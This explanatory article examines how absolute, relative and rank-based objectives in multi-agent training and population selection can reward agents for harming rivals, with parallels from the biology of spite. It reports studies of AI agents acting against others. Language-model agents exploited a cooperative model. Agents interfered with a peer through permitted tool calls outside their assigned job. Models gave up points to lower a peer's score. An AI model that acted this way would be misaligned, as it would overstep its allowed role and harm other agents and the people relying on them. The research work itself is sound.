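# Absolute-score versus relative-rank objectives in self-play and population-based training

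## What are absolute and relative objectives, and why does the choice matter?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several computer programs (agents) learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The designer must turn the outcome of each encounter into a score or a ranking, and training then favors behavior that improves it. An absolute objective counts only what the agent itself earns. A relative objective compares an agent's earnings with those of its rivals, so an agent can improve its result by earning more or by making its rivals earn less. A welfare objective combines the earnings of every agent that the game affects, usually by adding them. These objectives can favor the same behavior when agents don't affect one another's earnings, but they favor different behavior when an agent can give up some of its own earnings to reduce another's.

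Suppose agents A and B play a game that ends with 10 points for A and 8 for B. A's absolute score is 10. The score difference, which is the simplest relative score, is +2 for A and −2 for B. As a contest, the game is a win for A, and a ranking puts A first and B second. The two scores add up to a welfare sum of 18. Now suppose A can also give up 1 of its own points to reduce B's score by 5, which would end the game 9 to 3.

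| Way of judging the game | A earns 10, B earns 8 | A earns 9, B earns 3 | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's absolute score | 10 | 9 | worse by 1 |
| A's score difference | +2 | +6 | better by 4 |
| Win or loss | A wins | A wins | none |
| A's rank | first | first | none |
| Welfare sum | 18 | 12 | worse by 6 |

In the table, only the score difference rewards A for the attack. Wins and ranks don't, because A was already ahead. They would reward B for the same attack, which would end the game with 7 for B and 5 for A. B would score less than before but would win instead of losing and move from second place to first. An agent also seldom knows the final score in advance, so under these objectives even a leader may want a wider margin in case of bad luck.

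With a third agent, C, on 9.5 points, the same action can raise an agent's relative score and lower its rank. If A attacks B, A's lead over the average of its rivals grows from 1.25 to 2.75 points, but A falls to second place behind C, whose score doesn't change.

Caspar Oesterheld describes a starker case in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. He imagines a tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or exploit each other. Occasionally, a player can make the opponent lose 100 points without being noticed or losing any points itself. A player who only wants a high score has no reason to do this, but one who wants a high rank always does, and would even give up a few points for the chance. If players care about rank, a tournament with two entrants is fully zero-sum.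 With many entrants, the incentive to harm an opponent is weaker because a random opponent is unlikely to be a close rival.

The welfare sum also has a flaw. It ignores how the points are divided, so 18 points for A and none for B would total 18, the same as 10–8. One remedy is to multiply the scores instead of adding them, which gives 80 for 10–8 and 0 for 18–0. Another is to report the split separately. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) measures both efficiency, the group's total earnings per time step, and equality, on which 1 means equal shares. Its equality formula gives about 0.94 for the 10–8 game, 0.75 for the 9–3 game and 0.5 for an 18–0 game.

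### Zero-sum and general-sum games

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls a game zero-sum if the players' payoffs add up to zero whatever strategies they choose, and general-sum otherwise. Go is zero-sum when a win counts +1 and a loss −1. The game between A and B is general-sum because the attack lowers the players' total payoff. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) points out that in general-sum games one agent may gain without anyone else losing, which leaves room for cooperation.

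In a zero-sum game, maximizing an absolute score is equivalent to maximizing a relative one. With two players, if one's payoff is *u*, the other's is −*u* and the difference is 2*u*, so whatever maximizes the payoff also maximizes the difference. With *n* players, an agent's payoff minus the average payoff of its rivals is *n*/(*n* − 1) times its own payoff, which is also a fixed multiple.

Switching to relative scores turns a general-sum game into a zero-sum one. Each player's payoff is added to its own score, and the same amount in total is subtracted from the other players' scores, so the relative scores always sum to zero. Even if the original game allowed mutual gain, a player can now raise its score only at another's expense.

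### Where comparison enters training

Self-play means training an agent against current or past copies of itself. In the simplest version, the opponent is always the latest copy. This works well when an agent that beats a stronger opponent also beats weaker ones, but in a game like rock-paper-scissors the agent can cycle through the same strategies, so developers often mix in older copies. League training extends self-play to several agents with different roles, all of which face a growing pool of current and past opponents. In population-based training, many agents learn in parallel, and the system periodically replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones. Fitness is the measure the system uses to choose which agents to keep, copy or discard.

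An agent's fitness can be its average score or its record against other agents. A win rate is the share of its games that an agent wins, so it depends on whom the agent played. An Elo rating, familiar from chess, is estimated from game results so that the difference between two agents' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. In the standard formula, a lead of 400 points predicts about 10 wins in 11 games if there are no draws. Only the differences matter, so adding 100 points to every rating changes none of the predictions. Win rate and Elo both ignore the margin of victory, so a 10–8 win counts the same as a 9–3 win.

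A developer can compare agents when calculating the reward for each game, choosing which agents to copy, choosing opponents, or running the final evaluation. These uses are easy to confuse because one system may combine several of them. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019, used a relative score in its per-game reward. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each team rewards for things like collecting resources and then subtracted the reward that the opposing team had earned. This did little to change the aim, since one team's victory in Dota 2 is already the other's defeat.

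Subtracting an average from the reward does not always make an objective relative to opponents. Piche and colleagues subtract the average of the same agent's returns in other games that start from the same random seed. This compares the agent with its own other attempts, so harming an opponent earns no extra reward.

An agent's score relative to its rival's can affect whether the system copies it, even if every game rewards absolute points. If fitness is the score difference, an agent that earned 9 against a rival's 3 may survive where one that earned 10 against a rival's 8 would not. OpenAI Five was a single training run, so it did not depend on this kind of selection between members of a population.

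The choice of opponents matters less than the scoring. It changes what an agent practices against but not how each game is scored, so on its own it adds no reward for a rival's loss. OpenAI Five played its latest version in 80% of training games and older versions in the other 20%. Other systems use win rates to choose opponents that the learning agent still struggles to beat.

Final evaluation comes after learning. Berner and colleagues tracked progress with TrueSkill, a skill rating in the same family as Elo, and then opened the system to the public, where it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Such a ranking doesn't affect an agent that has finished training, but it becomes a fitness measure once the developer uses it to decide which version to keep and build on.

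### What an absolute objective still rewards

An agent that maximizes only its own score has reason to attack B only if the attack raises that score. In the first example, if A paid 1 point for the attack but took 3 of the 5 points that B loses, A would finish with 12 points instead of 10, and the absolute objective would favor the attack.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) observed agents learning something close to this in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. In their game Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove a player for a set time. Hitting earns no points, but it leaves more apples for the remaining player once the rival is removed. After 40 million steps of training, agents used the beam often when apples grew back slowly or removal lasted long, and less when apples were plentiful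 and removal was brief.

Language models start out fairly cooperative, but they too can learn to play greedily when each agent optimizes its own reward. Piche and colleagues trained several models this way on three two-player games, and in all three, average rewards fell to the level that greedy play produces. The agents also learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a more capable model that had not gone through this training and cooperated too readily.

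An absolute objective removes the reward for harming an opponent without helping oneself. In Cleanup, one of the two games that Gallego uses, an agent can fire a penalty beam that takes 1 point from itself and 50 from its target. With two players, the shot is worth 49 points if the objective is score difference. If the objective is absolute score, the agent loses 1 point, unless removing the target for 25 steps frees up enough apples to make up for it.

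### Incentive, behavior and disposition

The scoring rule and the game together determine whether an agent has an incentive to harm others. It has one when harming someone would raise its own result, but it still may not do any harm. It may never discover the attack, or every attack available in the game may lower its own score too much. Oesterheld suspects that this is usually the case in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, even though prizes are based on rank.

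Harmful behavior can also appear without an incentive for it. In Gallego's experiments, two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the programs that controlled the agents. All ten agents in a game ran the same program, and the models' task was to raise the agents' average reward. Fighting could only waste moves. Yet when the models received only that average as feedback, some of the programs they wrote contained elaborate combat routines.

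A spiteful disposition goes a step further. It is a motive to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. Hostile acts in a single game, however many, cannot establish this motive. Taylor sets a demanding test in *Measurement Research Agenda*, a 2024 plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent extreme suffering from advanced AI. Under this test, a system has a preference for a consequence if it picks actions that it believes will make that consequence more likely, and does so across a wide range of contexts, including contexts outside its training.

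By that standard, current evidence on envy in language models is evidence about behavior. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) had eight models choose between point allocations for themselves and a peer. In one case, the model could take 5 points and give the peer 7, or take 4 and give the peer 1, so giving up one point lowered the peer's score by 6. The experimenters then told the model whether it was ahead or behind and let it reconsider. Some models gave up points to reduce the peer's advantage, while others took the most for themselves. But the prompts introduced the rivalry, so the same choice may come from treating the task as a game to win or from a preference for harming the peer.

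### The proposal to select on absolute performance

The idea that developers should avoid relative selection for safety reasons comes from *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023). They worry that if training keeps the agent with the highest fitness, an agent can improve its chances by lowering the fitness of others, which makes a preference for harming others a direct proxy for success. Whether training instills motives in this way is a separate question. In one line of a list of possible changes to training, they suggest choosing among candidate models by absolute performance when the models interact. The list also includes some reward for benefiting others and replacing zero-sum games with tasks that build the same abilities.

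Macé and colleagues worry mainly about conflict between AI systems. When two agents bargain under uncertainty, each weighs the gain from a tougher demand against the risk of a fight that hurts both. If a fight would destroy one unit of value on each side, a selfish agent counts a loss of 1. A spiteful agent that counts the other's loss as a gain, at half the weight of its own, counts a net loss of only 0.5. It also gets more out of winning, because the loser is left with less, so it will take risks that the selfish agent would decline. They add that a spiteful system might do harm for its own sake. They also expect preferences to be harder to change than other traits, because agents tend to protect what they want, and so they hope that a change in training that takes little effort could limit the damage even if developers fail to give a system the goals they intended.

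They present this as a direction for research and report no experiment. They are not confident that anyone can reduce spite in a system whose goals have already gone wrong, and they rate the work as only moderately more likely to help than hurt, partly because rivals might offer worse terms to an AI that seems less spiteful. They also accept that developers will need evidence that such changes do not significantly harm competitiveness. About a year and a half later, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) still called it a largely open question whether rewarding agents for relative performance makes them more prone to conflict than training them on absolute performance.

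## When does selection by rank reward harming rivals?

In a group of *N* agents, an agent's relative score is its own payoff minus the average payoff of the other *N* − 1:

relative score = own payoff − (sum of the other agents' payoffs) ÷ (*N* − 1)

An agent can therefore gain from harming a rival, but only if doing so lowers the rivals' average score by more than it lowers the agent's own score. Some systems subtract the average of the whole group, including the agent. This multiplies every relative score by (*N* − 1)/*N*, so the same actions still benefit the agent.

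### Harm to one rival

Suppose an action lowers the agent's score by *c* points and one rival's score by *h* points, and leaves all other scores unchanged. The average score of the *N* − 1 rivals falls by *h*/(*N* − 1), so the agent's score relative to that average changes by *h*/(*N* − 1) − *c*. The action raises the agent's relative score when *h*/(*N* − 1) is greater than *c*.

The table uses numbers from the penalty beam in the game Cleanup, where the shooter loses 1 point and the target loses 50. The last column is for a hypothetical beam that hits every rival at once, with the shooter still losing only 1 point.

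| Agents (*N*) | Fall in the rivals' average from one hit | Shooter's relative score after hitting one rival | Shooter's relative score after hitting all rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | +49 | +49 |
| 5 | 12.5 | +11.5 | +49 |
| 30 | 1.72 | +0.72 | +49 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | −0.95 | +49 |

Firing the ordinary beam gives the shooter a net advantage in groups of fewer than 51 agents, breaks even at 51, and is a net disadvantage in larger groups. The break-even size is 1 + *h*/*c*, so it rises if the shooter loses fewer points per shot. If the shooter lost only a tenth of a point, shooting would be an advantage in groups of up to 500. If it lost nothing, shooting would be an advantage in a group of any size, though the gain would be tiny in a large one. The biology of spite has a similar threshold.

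An agent can't avoid the limit by shooting every rival in turn. With 1,000 agents, it would lose 999 points to take 50 from each rival. In general, it would lose (*N* − 1) × *c* points to lower its rivals' average by *h*, which is worthwhile under the same condition as a single shot.

### Harm to every rival

The calculation changes when one action hurts all rivals at once. If it lowers the agent's score by *c* and each rival's score by *h*, the rivals' average falls by the full *h*, and the agent gains relative to that average whenever *h* is greater than *c*. This condition doesn't depend on the number of agents, so a large population gives no protection.

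Actions like this are common wherever agents share a market, a resource or a joint project. *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2008) studies a market in which three firms sell the same good, production costs nothing, and the price is 120 minus total output. When each firm makes 30 units, the price is 30 and each earns 900. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no firm can earn more by changing only its own output. If one firm makes 31 units instead, the price falls to 29, and that firm earns 899 while its rivals earn 870 each. It loses 1 and each rival loses 30, so its relative score rises by 29.

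Adding more firms would not stop this. A firm's lead over equally sized rivals is the price times the extra units it sells, so while the price is above zero, a firm gets ahead by producing slightly more than the others. Firms that care only about relative profit keep expanding until the price reaches zero and nobody earns anything. With three firms, that happens at 40 units each. They would have earned 1,200 each if they had kept output to 20 units each.

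An agent can also harm its rivals by slacking in a joint project. Ania (2005), in *Evolutionary stability and Nash equilibrium in finite populations*, discusses games in which everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Suppose each player receives twice the lowest effort, minus its own effort. If all give 10, all earn 10. If one player gives 9, it earns 9 and everyone else earns 8. The slacker loses 1 point and each of the others loses 2, however many there are. Any common level of effort is a Nash equilibrium, because giving either more or less than the others lowers a player's own payoff. But only zero effort is evolutionarily stable in the sense Ania takes from the economist Mark Schaffer, which requires that once everybody has adopted a strategy, no single deviator can earn more than the rest. When all the rivals behave alike, this is equivalent to requiring that no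 deviation can raise the deviator's relative score. Ania concludes that the strategies that are stable in this sense are the same as the Nash equilibrium strategies only in exceptional cases.

### Why raw scores don't remove the contest

If only a fixed number of agents can survive, each agent's survival depends on what the others earn, even when selection uses the points each agent earns without subtracting the rivals' average. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) rank agents by their raw reward. An agent in the bottom 20% copies the weights and training settings of a randomly chosen agent in the top 20%, with slight changes to the settings.

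Suppose ten agents trained this way could also attack each other, and the bottom two are replaced. The agents in eighth, ninth and tenth place have 45, 40 and 30 points. If the ninth gives up 1 point to lower the eighth's score by 50, it finishes with 39 against the eighth's −5 and survives. The attack lowers its absolute score but saves it from replacement, even though no formula subtracts one agent's points from another's. Jaderberg and colleagues also try rules under which each agent looks at one random member of the population and copies that member if it has a better score, so the outcome there also depends on relative scores.

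Apesteguia and colleagues assume that the three firms in the market never consider relative profit. Each firm copies whichever output earned the highest raw profit in the previous round, and occasionally tries a random quantity. While the price is above cost, the largest producer earns the most, so the others copy it, and in the long run each firm produces 40 units and earns zero profit. This result, which the economist Fernando Vega-Redondo proved in 1997, comes entirely from selection on absolute earnings.

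People behave somewhat like this too. Apesteguia and colleagues had 45 students play the market game in groups of three for 60 rounds. The students did not know the payoff formula but saw what the others in their group chose and earned, and the experimenters paid them for their own points. The most common choice was 40, and average profits were about 40% below the Nash level. In theory, the prediction can fail if one firm has even a slight cost advantage. That firm can still earn the most after a small enough change in its output, so the others copy the change, and a series of such steps can move the market away from 40. But choices looked the same in groups where one student received a fixed bonus of 50 points a round. The experiment doesn't settle whether the students were copying success or trying to beat each other.

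Macé and colleagues propose selecting interacting agents on absolute performance. The danger they describe, that an agent can win selection by lowering others' fitness, exists whether fitness means raw points or a points difference. Selecting on absolute performance removes this incentive if the developer keeps every agent above a fixed bar, however many pass, but not if the developer keeps the best ten or raises the bar as the population improves. Splitting the pool so that agents never play those they compete with for places also removes the incentive.

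Raw rewards still affect agents between rounds of selection. The game-playing agents of Jaderberg and colleagues train for 1 to 10 million steps between chances of replacement. If each game rewards an agent for its own points, this training discourages attacks that only lose it points, and selection has to counteract that effect.

### What else has to be true

Selection by rank rewards harm only if the agent can affect the agents that the system compares it with. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) modifies the replicator equation, the standard model of how strategies spread in a very large population. In the standard equation, a strategy grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. One agent's attack on one partner barely moves that average, so harm that lowers the attacker's own payoff dies out. Morgan and Steiglitz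 instead let growth depend on the payoff difference within each pair that meets. Harm is then rewarded whenever the victim loses more than the attacker, however many agents there are. So the *N* in the formula is the number of agents in the comparison, which may be far smaller than the population. If a system pits two of its 1,000 agents against each other and copies the higher scorer over the lower, the beam is worth 49 points, not −0.95.

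A designer can also make the comparison only part of the objective. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), for instance, models each agent in a debate as pursuing a weighted sum of doing the task well and winning. If the objective subtracts *w* times the rivals' average score, harming one rival raises an agent's objective when *w* × *h*/(*N* − 1) is greater than *c*. With a weight of 0.1, using the beam still raises the objective in groups of up to five and leaves it unchanged in groups of six. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) treats a weight of this kind, which Morgan and Steiglitz introduced, as a "degree of spite" and asks which degree evolution would favor in different games.

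Harming a rival must also take little from a player's own payoff, and whether it does depends on the game. Ania proves that if every change of strategy moves a player's own payoff by more than anyone else's, relative and absolute scoring lead to the same stable strategies. In such a game *h* is always smaller than *c*. At the other extreme, a player can harm a rival without lowering its own payoff. In Ania's example of two firms that compete on price, the cheaper firm has to serve every customer, and large orders are expensive to fill. If both charge 2, both earn nothing. A firm that raises its price loses its customers and still earns nothing, but its rival must now supply the whole market and loses 16. A price of 2 is therefore unstable under relative scoring, although it is a Nash equilibrium. The only stable price under relative scoring is 3.33, at which both firms make a profit, so relative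 scoring can leave both firms better off than they would be at a Nash equilibrium.

Even when the objective rewards harming a rival, an agent may not act on that incentive unless its situation also pushes it to. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) examines language-model agents that can interfere with a peer through an ordinary tool call that the system permits but that is outside their assigned job. The agents interfered when three conditions held together: the peer's success lowered their own reward, they could see that they were losing, and a single action would turn the peer's lead into their own. None of these was enough alone. The scoring formula accounts for the first and third conditions but has no term for being behind. In one setting, 43 of the 44 violations came from an agent that the peer was blocking from a slot at that moment.

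Finally, selection has to be strong enough for the gain to matter. With 30 agents, the beam is worth 0.72 points. If luck moves each agent's score by 20 points from one evaluation to the next, such a small edge will seldom decide who survives. Under one of the rules Jaderberg and colleagues use, an agent copies another only if the other's lead over the last ten episodes is statistically significant, which would filter out many such edges. A gain of 49 points would be much easier to detect. Weak selection makes attackers spread more slowly, but it doesn't reverse the incentive, because it dampens the effect of the attack's disadvantages as much as that of its benefits.

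### Close rivals and top places

Under rank, unlike relative score, a rival's loss counts only if it changes the order. The two objectives can still agree on average. Suppose about 1,000 agents have evenly spaced scores, with one agent per point. If an agent in the middle gives up 1 point to make a random opponent lose 50, the agent drops about one place. The opponent falls below it only if that opponent was less than 50 points ahead, which is true of about one opponent in twenty. The agent therefore loses about one place and gains about a twentieth of a place on average, so the attack worsens its expected rank, just as it worsens its relative score. With *d* agents per point, an attack that lowers the attacker's score by *c* and the opponent's by *h* loses the attacker *c* × *d* places and gains it *h* × *d*/(*N* − 1) on average. The *d* cancels, so the attack helps only if *h*/(*N* − 1)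 exceeds *c*, which is the same condition as under relative score.

That agreement depends on choosing the victim at random. An agent that can target the rival just ahead gains a full place however large the field is, and it loses no places by attacking if no rival is within *c* points below it. The benefit of attacking then depends on how many rivals have close scores.

Selection by rank most clearly rewards harming rivals when two contenders lead the field. Suppose 1,000 agents compete, the system copies only the winner, A has 900 points, B has 895 and nobody else has more than 700. If B gives up 1 point to lower A's score by 50, B wins by 894 to 850. B's score relative to the field's average drops by 0.95, but the other 998 agents don't affect who comes first. In his article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Oesterheld notes that games between two such contenders become effectively zero-sum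 if each can recognize the other. If B couldn't recognize A, it would have to attack all 999 opponents to be sure of hitting A, and losing a point for each attack would put it far behind.

Rewarding only the top places also favors risky play. In Oesterheld's example, one strategy has a 10% chance of scoring 100 and coming first, and otherwise scores 0 and comes last. Another reliably scores 90 and finishes between 10th and 20th. The second strategy's average score is nine times as high, but if only the top three are rewarded, the first is the better choice. Similarly, people competing for rank in forecasting contests may do better by reporting probabilities they don't believe.

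The incentive to gamble is a separate fault from the incentive to harm rivals, because a gamble can succeed without harming anyone. But the two can combine, since an attack on the leader that usually backfires is also a gamble. An agent with no other way to reach a top place loses little by trying it.

### Comparing attempts that never meet

Many training methods compare agents' scores without rewarding harm, because the agents can't affect each other. In the population-based training of Jaderberg and colleagues, for example, agents learn in separate copies of Atari games, three-dimensional mazes and small StarCraft II tasks. An agent can move up the ranking only by scoring more, since nothing it does reaches the others, so *h* is zero in the formula. This separation matters because the populations are small. They range from 10 to 80, and Jaderberg and colleagues find that 20 to 40 is enough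 for consistent gains. If agents in a group of 40 could fire the Cleanup beam at each other, selection would reward them for doing so.

Evolution strategies, another population-based method, go further and replace scores with ranks. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) make many randomly altered copies of one neural network, run each copy through its own episode, convert the scores to ranks, and use the ranks to shift the network toward the alterations that did best. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) gives a common formula, rank divided by *N*, minus 0.5, where the worst copy has rank 1. Five copies would receive −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, however far apart their scores were. Salimans and colleagues use ranks to keep a few extreme scores from dominating the update and to make training less likely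 to get stuck early on.

The usual alternative is to subtract the group's average score and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes both versions in the training of language models, where a population of 30 has been enough. In a population that small, using the beam against a rival would be worthwhile. One copy's score can look better because another did badly, but the copies have no beam or other way to make that happen.

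Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models to reason, compares answers in the same way. The model writes several answers to one question, and each answer's reward, minus the group's average and divided by the group's standard deviation, determines how strongly training reinforces it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports using groups of 16 to train DeepSeek's reasoning model. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each right answer gets a value of about 1.7. If only one is right, it gets about 3.9. A right answer is therefore reinforced more strongly when more of the others fail. But as *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes, the answers in a group are independent, so none can make another fail.

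Subtracting the group average can reward harming rivals when attempts interact. *MARSHAL* (2025) trains a language model by having it play strategy games against itself. It starts from a simple extension of GRPO that puts all the players' records from a game into one group, then changes how it values each player's moves. In the simple version, a player that lowers its opponent's reward also lowers the group average subtracted from its own reward. Suppose the model plays 16 two-player games, which gives a group of 32 records, and a player fires the Cleanup beam in one of them. The shot takes 1 point from that player and 50 from its opponent, which lowers the average by 51/32, or about 1.6. Ignoring the division by the standard deviation, the player's net gain is about 0.6. Although one model controls both sides, the update credits the moves of the side that fired. Attempts that share a server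 or a set of files could raise the same problem if one can spoil another's work.

### Two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, absolute and relative scores favor the same actions, since no action can lower both players' scores. Ania proves more generally that if a game treats all players alike and its payoffs always add up to the same total, a strategy is stable under relative scoring if and only if everyone playing it is a Nash equilibrium. Switching from relative to absolute selection therefore does little to change the incentive for agents trained on wins and losses at Go. A developer who wants to change it would have to change the game or its payoffs.

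With three or more players, selection by rank can still reward harming a rival in a zero-sum game, because the points the victim loses may go to a third player. Suppose A has 10 points, B has 10.5 and C has 2. A gives up 1 point to make B lose 5, and C gains all 6. A then has 9, B has 5.5 and C has 8. A has moved from second place to first, even though its relative score (its own score minus the average of the other two) has fallen from 3.75 to 2.25.

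In general-sum games, the choice of scoring rule can decide the outcome. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010) give a small example in *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*, in which two players each choose between two actions. If both choose the first, they earn 4 each. If both choose the second, they earn nothing. If they choose differently, the one who took the second action earns 2 and the other earns 1. A player maximizing its own score should take the first action whatever the other does. But against an opponent who takes the first action, switching to the second lowers the player's score by 2 and the opponent's by 3, which turns a tie into a lead of 1. Under relative scoring, the only stable outcome is that both take the second action and earn nothing. Raising the payoff of 4 to 400 wouldn't change this, because players who earn the same amount have relative scores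 of zero.

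## What does the biology of spite predict for small populations?

In 1970, the evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton derived the threshold *h*/(*N* − 1) > *c* from genetics, without using scores or rankings. He wanted to know whether natural selection could produce an animal that harms its own prospects in order to harm another's more. Biologists call an act spiteful if it reduces the lifetime number of surviving offspring of both the actor and the victim. The definition concerns effects, so it applies to bacteria as well as apes. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (2024) distinguishes evolutionary spite from psychological spite and calls clear examples of the evolutionary kind extraordinarily rare.

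### Hamilton's negative relatedness

Hamilton had already explained why animals help their relatives. A helpful act reduces the actor's reproduction by *C* and increases the recipient's by *B*. Selection favors the act when *rB* is greater than *C*, where *r* is the relatedness between the two (Frank, 2013). Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a gene for helping siblings spreads if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses.

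When an act harms the recipient, *B* is negative. If it also harms the actor, selection can favor it only if *r* is negative too, so that *rB* is positive. Hamilton at first thought this impossible. He changed his mind after discussions with George Price, according to *Spite* (Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2001). Relatedness can be negative because it is measured against the population average. An actor is positively related to individuals that share more of its genes than the average member does, and negatively related to those that share fewer.

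Hamilton's average covers the whole population, including the actor. Since the actor is identical to itself, it pulls the average up, and everyone else falls slightly below it. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, give the calculation. Let *Q* be the probability that the actor shares a given gene with another member of a well-mixed population of *N*. Then:

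average similarity = 1/*N* + *Q* × (*N* − 1)/*N*

relatedness to anyone else = (*Q* − average similarity) ÷ (1 − average similarity) = −1/(*N* − 1)

*Q* cancels, so relatedness to everyone else depends only on population size. It is −0.25 in a population of 5 and about −0.001 in a population of 1,000. If an attack costs the actor *c* and the victim *h*, then under Hamilton's rule, selection favors the attack when *h*/(*N* − 1) is greater than *c*. This is the same condition as under relative scoring, because a gene spreads by increasing its share of the population, and an individual can increase its share by reducing everyone else's.

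Hamilton didn't expect this to matter much in nature. He pointed out that very small populations tend to die out, so biologists would seldom see the harm that evolves in them.

### Schaffer's finite populations

Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, reached a similar conclusion from game theory. The biologist John Maynard Smith had defined an evolutionarily stable strategy as one that no rare mutant can beat once everyone plays it. His standard definition assumed an infinite population whose members meet in pairs. Schaffer extended it to populations and contests of any size.

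Suppose one mutant lives among *N* − 1 ordinary players, and everyone meets everyone else in pairs. The mutant meets only ordinary players. An ordinary player meets the mutant once in every *N* − 1 contests and its own kind in the rest. The ordinary strategy passes Schaffer's test if

mutant's payoff against an ordinary player ≤ [ordinary player's payoff against the mutant + (*N* − 2) × ordinary player's payoff against its own kind] ÷ (*N* − 1)

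Suppose ordinary players earn 0 against each other, and a mutant attacks every partner, losing *c* per attack while the partner loses *h*. The mutant averages −*c* and the others average −*h*/(*N* − 1), so not attacking is stable only if *h*/(*N* − 1) is no greater than *c*. In an infinite population, the mutant's effect on the others' average vanishes, so the standard definition of evolutionary stability cannot favor harming others at a loss to oneself. Schaffer concludes that in a finite population, players of a stable strategy act both to raise their own payoffs and to lower their competitors', and do so more strongly when the population is smaller.

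In a 2014 model by the philosophers Patrick Forber and Rory Smead, which *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* restates, making cooperation more valuable favors spite because a spiteful individual then has more to withhold. Individuals meet in pairs. A prosocial individual gives its partner a payoff of *b* instead of the baseline of 1, while a spiteful one gives up *a* of its own payoff to withhold that benefit. Selection favors spite when *b* > *a*(*N* − 1) + 1, which is the same threshold as before because the victim loses *b* − 1. If *a* is 0.1, *b* has to exceed 10.9 in a population of 100 but only 3.4 in a population of 25.

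Forber and Smead's simulations support this, with the strongest effect in small populations, such as 25 individuals. Some of the effect is due to chance, which largely decides which type takes over when *b* is large, because the payoff that a spiteful individual gives up is then small next to everyone's total payoff. Even after Forber and Smead removed the advantage that comes from finite population size, spite won more often as *b* grew, up to a limit of half the populations. *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* adds a penalty when two spiteful individuals meet. With a penalty of 1, a *b* of 26 and 100 individuals, selection favors spite only until about 16 of them are spiteful.

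### Oversized territories

In 1977, the biologist Jared Verner proposed that animals might hold territories larger than they need in order to keep others from breeding. Nancy Knowlton and Geoffrey Parker modeled the idea mathematically two years later, and Patel and colleagues rebuilt the model. In the model, individuals compete for land within local groups. Taking more land lowers the owner's fertility by *a* per unit, leaves less land for the neighbors, and reduces the number of offspring that will compete for land in the next generation.

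Selection stops at a territory size of 1/(*aN*), where *N* is the total population. With *a* at 0.05, that is 2 units in a population of 10, 1 unit in a population of 20 and 0.2 units in a population of 100. Doubling the population halves the territory because reduced competition benefits everyone's offspring, and only about one in *N* of those offspring is the owner's.

In this model, the result doesn't depend on how many offspring leave their home group, because two effects cancel exactly. If few leave, an owner's neighbors are mostly relatives, which should make harming them less worthwhile. But the neighbors' offspring then also compete mainly with the owner's offspring, which makes harming the neighbors more worthwhile.

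### Is the harm selfish or spiteful?

Knowlton and Parker called the oversized territories they described a case of indiscriminate spite, meaning harm aimed at others regardless of kinship. Patel and colleagues argue that the behavior is selfish, because they measure fitness by the number of offspring that survive to adulthood, not the number produced. In a population of constant size, each offspring that an attack prevents leaves a place for another, and some of those places go to the attacker's own offspring.

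Take a population of five in which one individual attacks another at random. The attacker produces 1 fewer offspring and the victim 9 fewer. That frees 10 places, which the five share equally.

| | Loss from the attack | Share of the freed places | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Victim | −9 | +2 | −7 |
| Three bystanders together | 0 | +6 | +6 |
| Whole population | −10 | +10 | 0 |

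Patel and colleagues compare two ways of putting these numbers into Hamilton's rule. One, which might be called separate accounting, treats attacker, victim and bystanders as three groups and uses the total effects. It measures the attacker's relatedness to the victim relative to the bystanders. Because the attacker chose its victim at random, the victim and the bystanders are equally similar to the attacker, so relatedness is zero. The victim's loss then drops out of the rule, leaving the attacker's gain of 1. The attack is selfish because selection favors it for giving the attacker more surviving offspring.

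The other method, pooled accounting, counts the attacker among those who share the freed places. The attacker's effect on itself is then −1, so the attack looks like a sacrifice. Relatedness is measured against the whole population, which gives −1/4, and multiplying this by the victim's loss of −9 gives a benefit of 2.25. The sum is +1.25, so selection favors the attack here too, but the attack now looks spiteful. Patel and colleagues argue that the 2.25 represents the places that the attacker's own offspring gain, rather than a benefit to kin.

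The two methods always agree on the direction of selection. If the victim lost only 3 offspring, the attacker would get back 0.8 of a place for the 1 it gave up. Separate accounting would give −0.2 and pooled accounting −0.25. Both reach zero when the victim loses 4, which is (*N* − 1) × *c*. The results differ only by a factor of (*N* − 1)/*N*, as they do when a training system subtracts the whole group's average instead of the rivals' average.

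Under separate accounting, spite in the strict sense requires kin discrimination. The attacker must target individuals less similar to it than the bystanders are, so that its relatives take the freed places. An attacker that can't distinguish between the two groups has no negative relatedness to exploit, however small the population.

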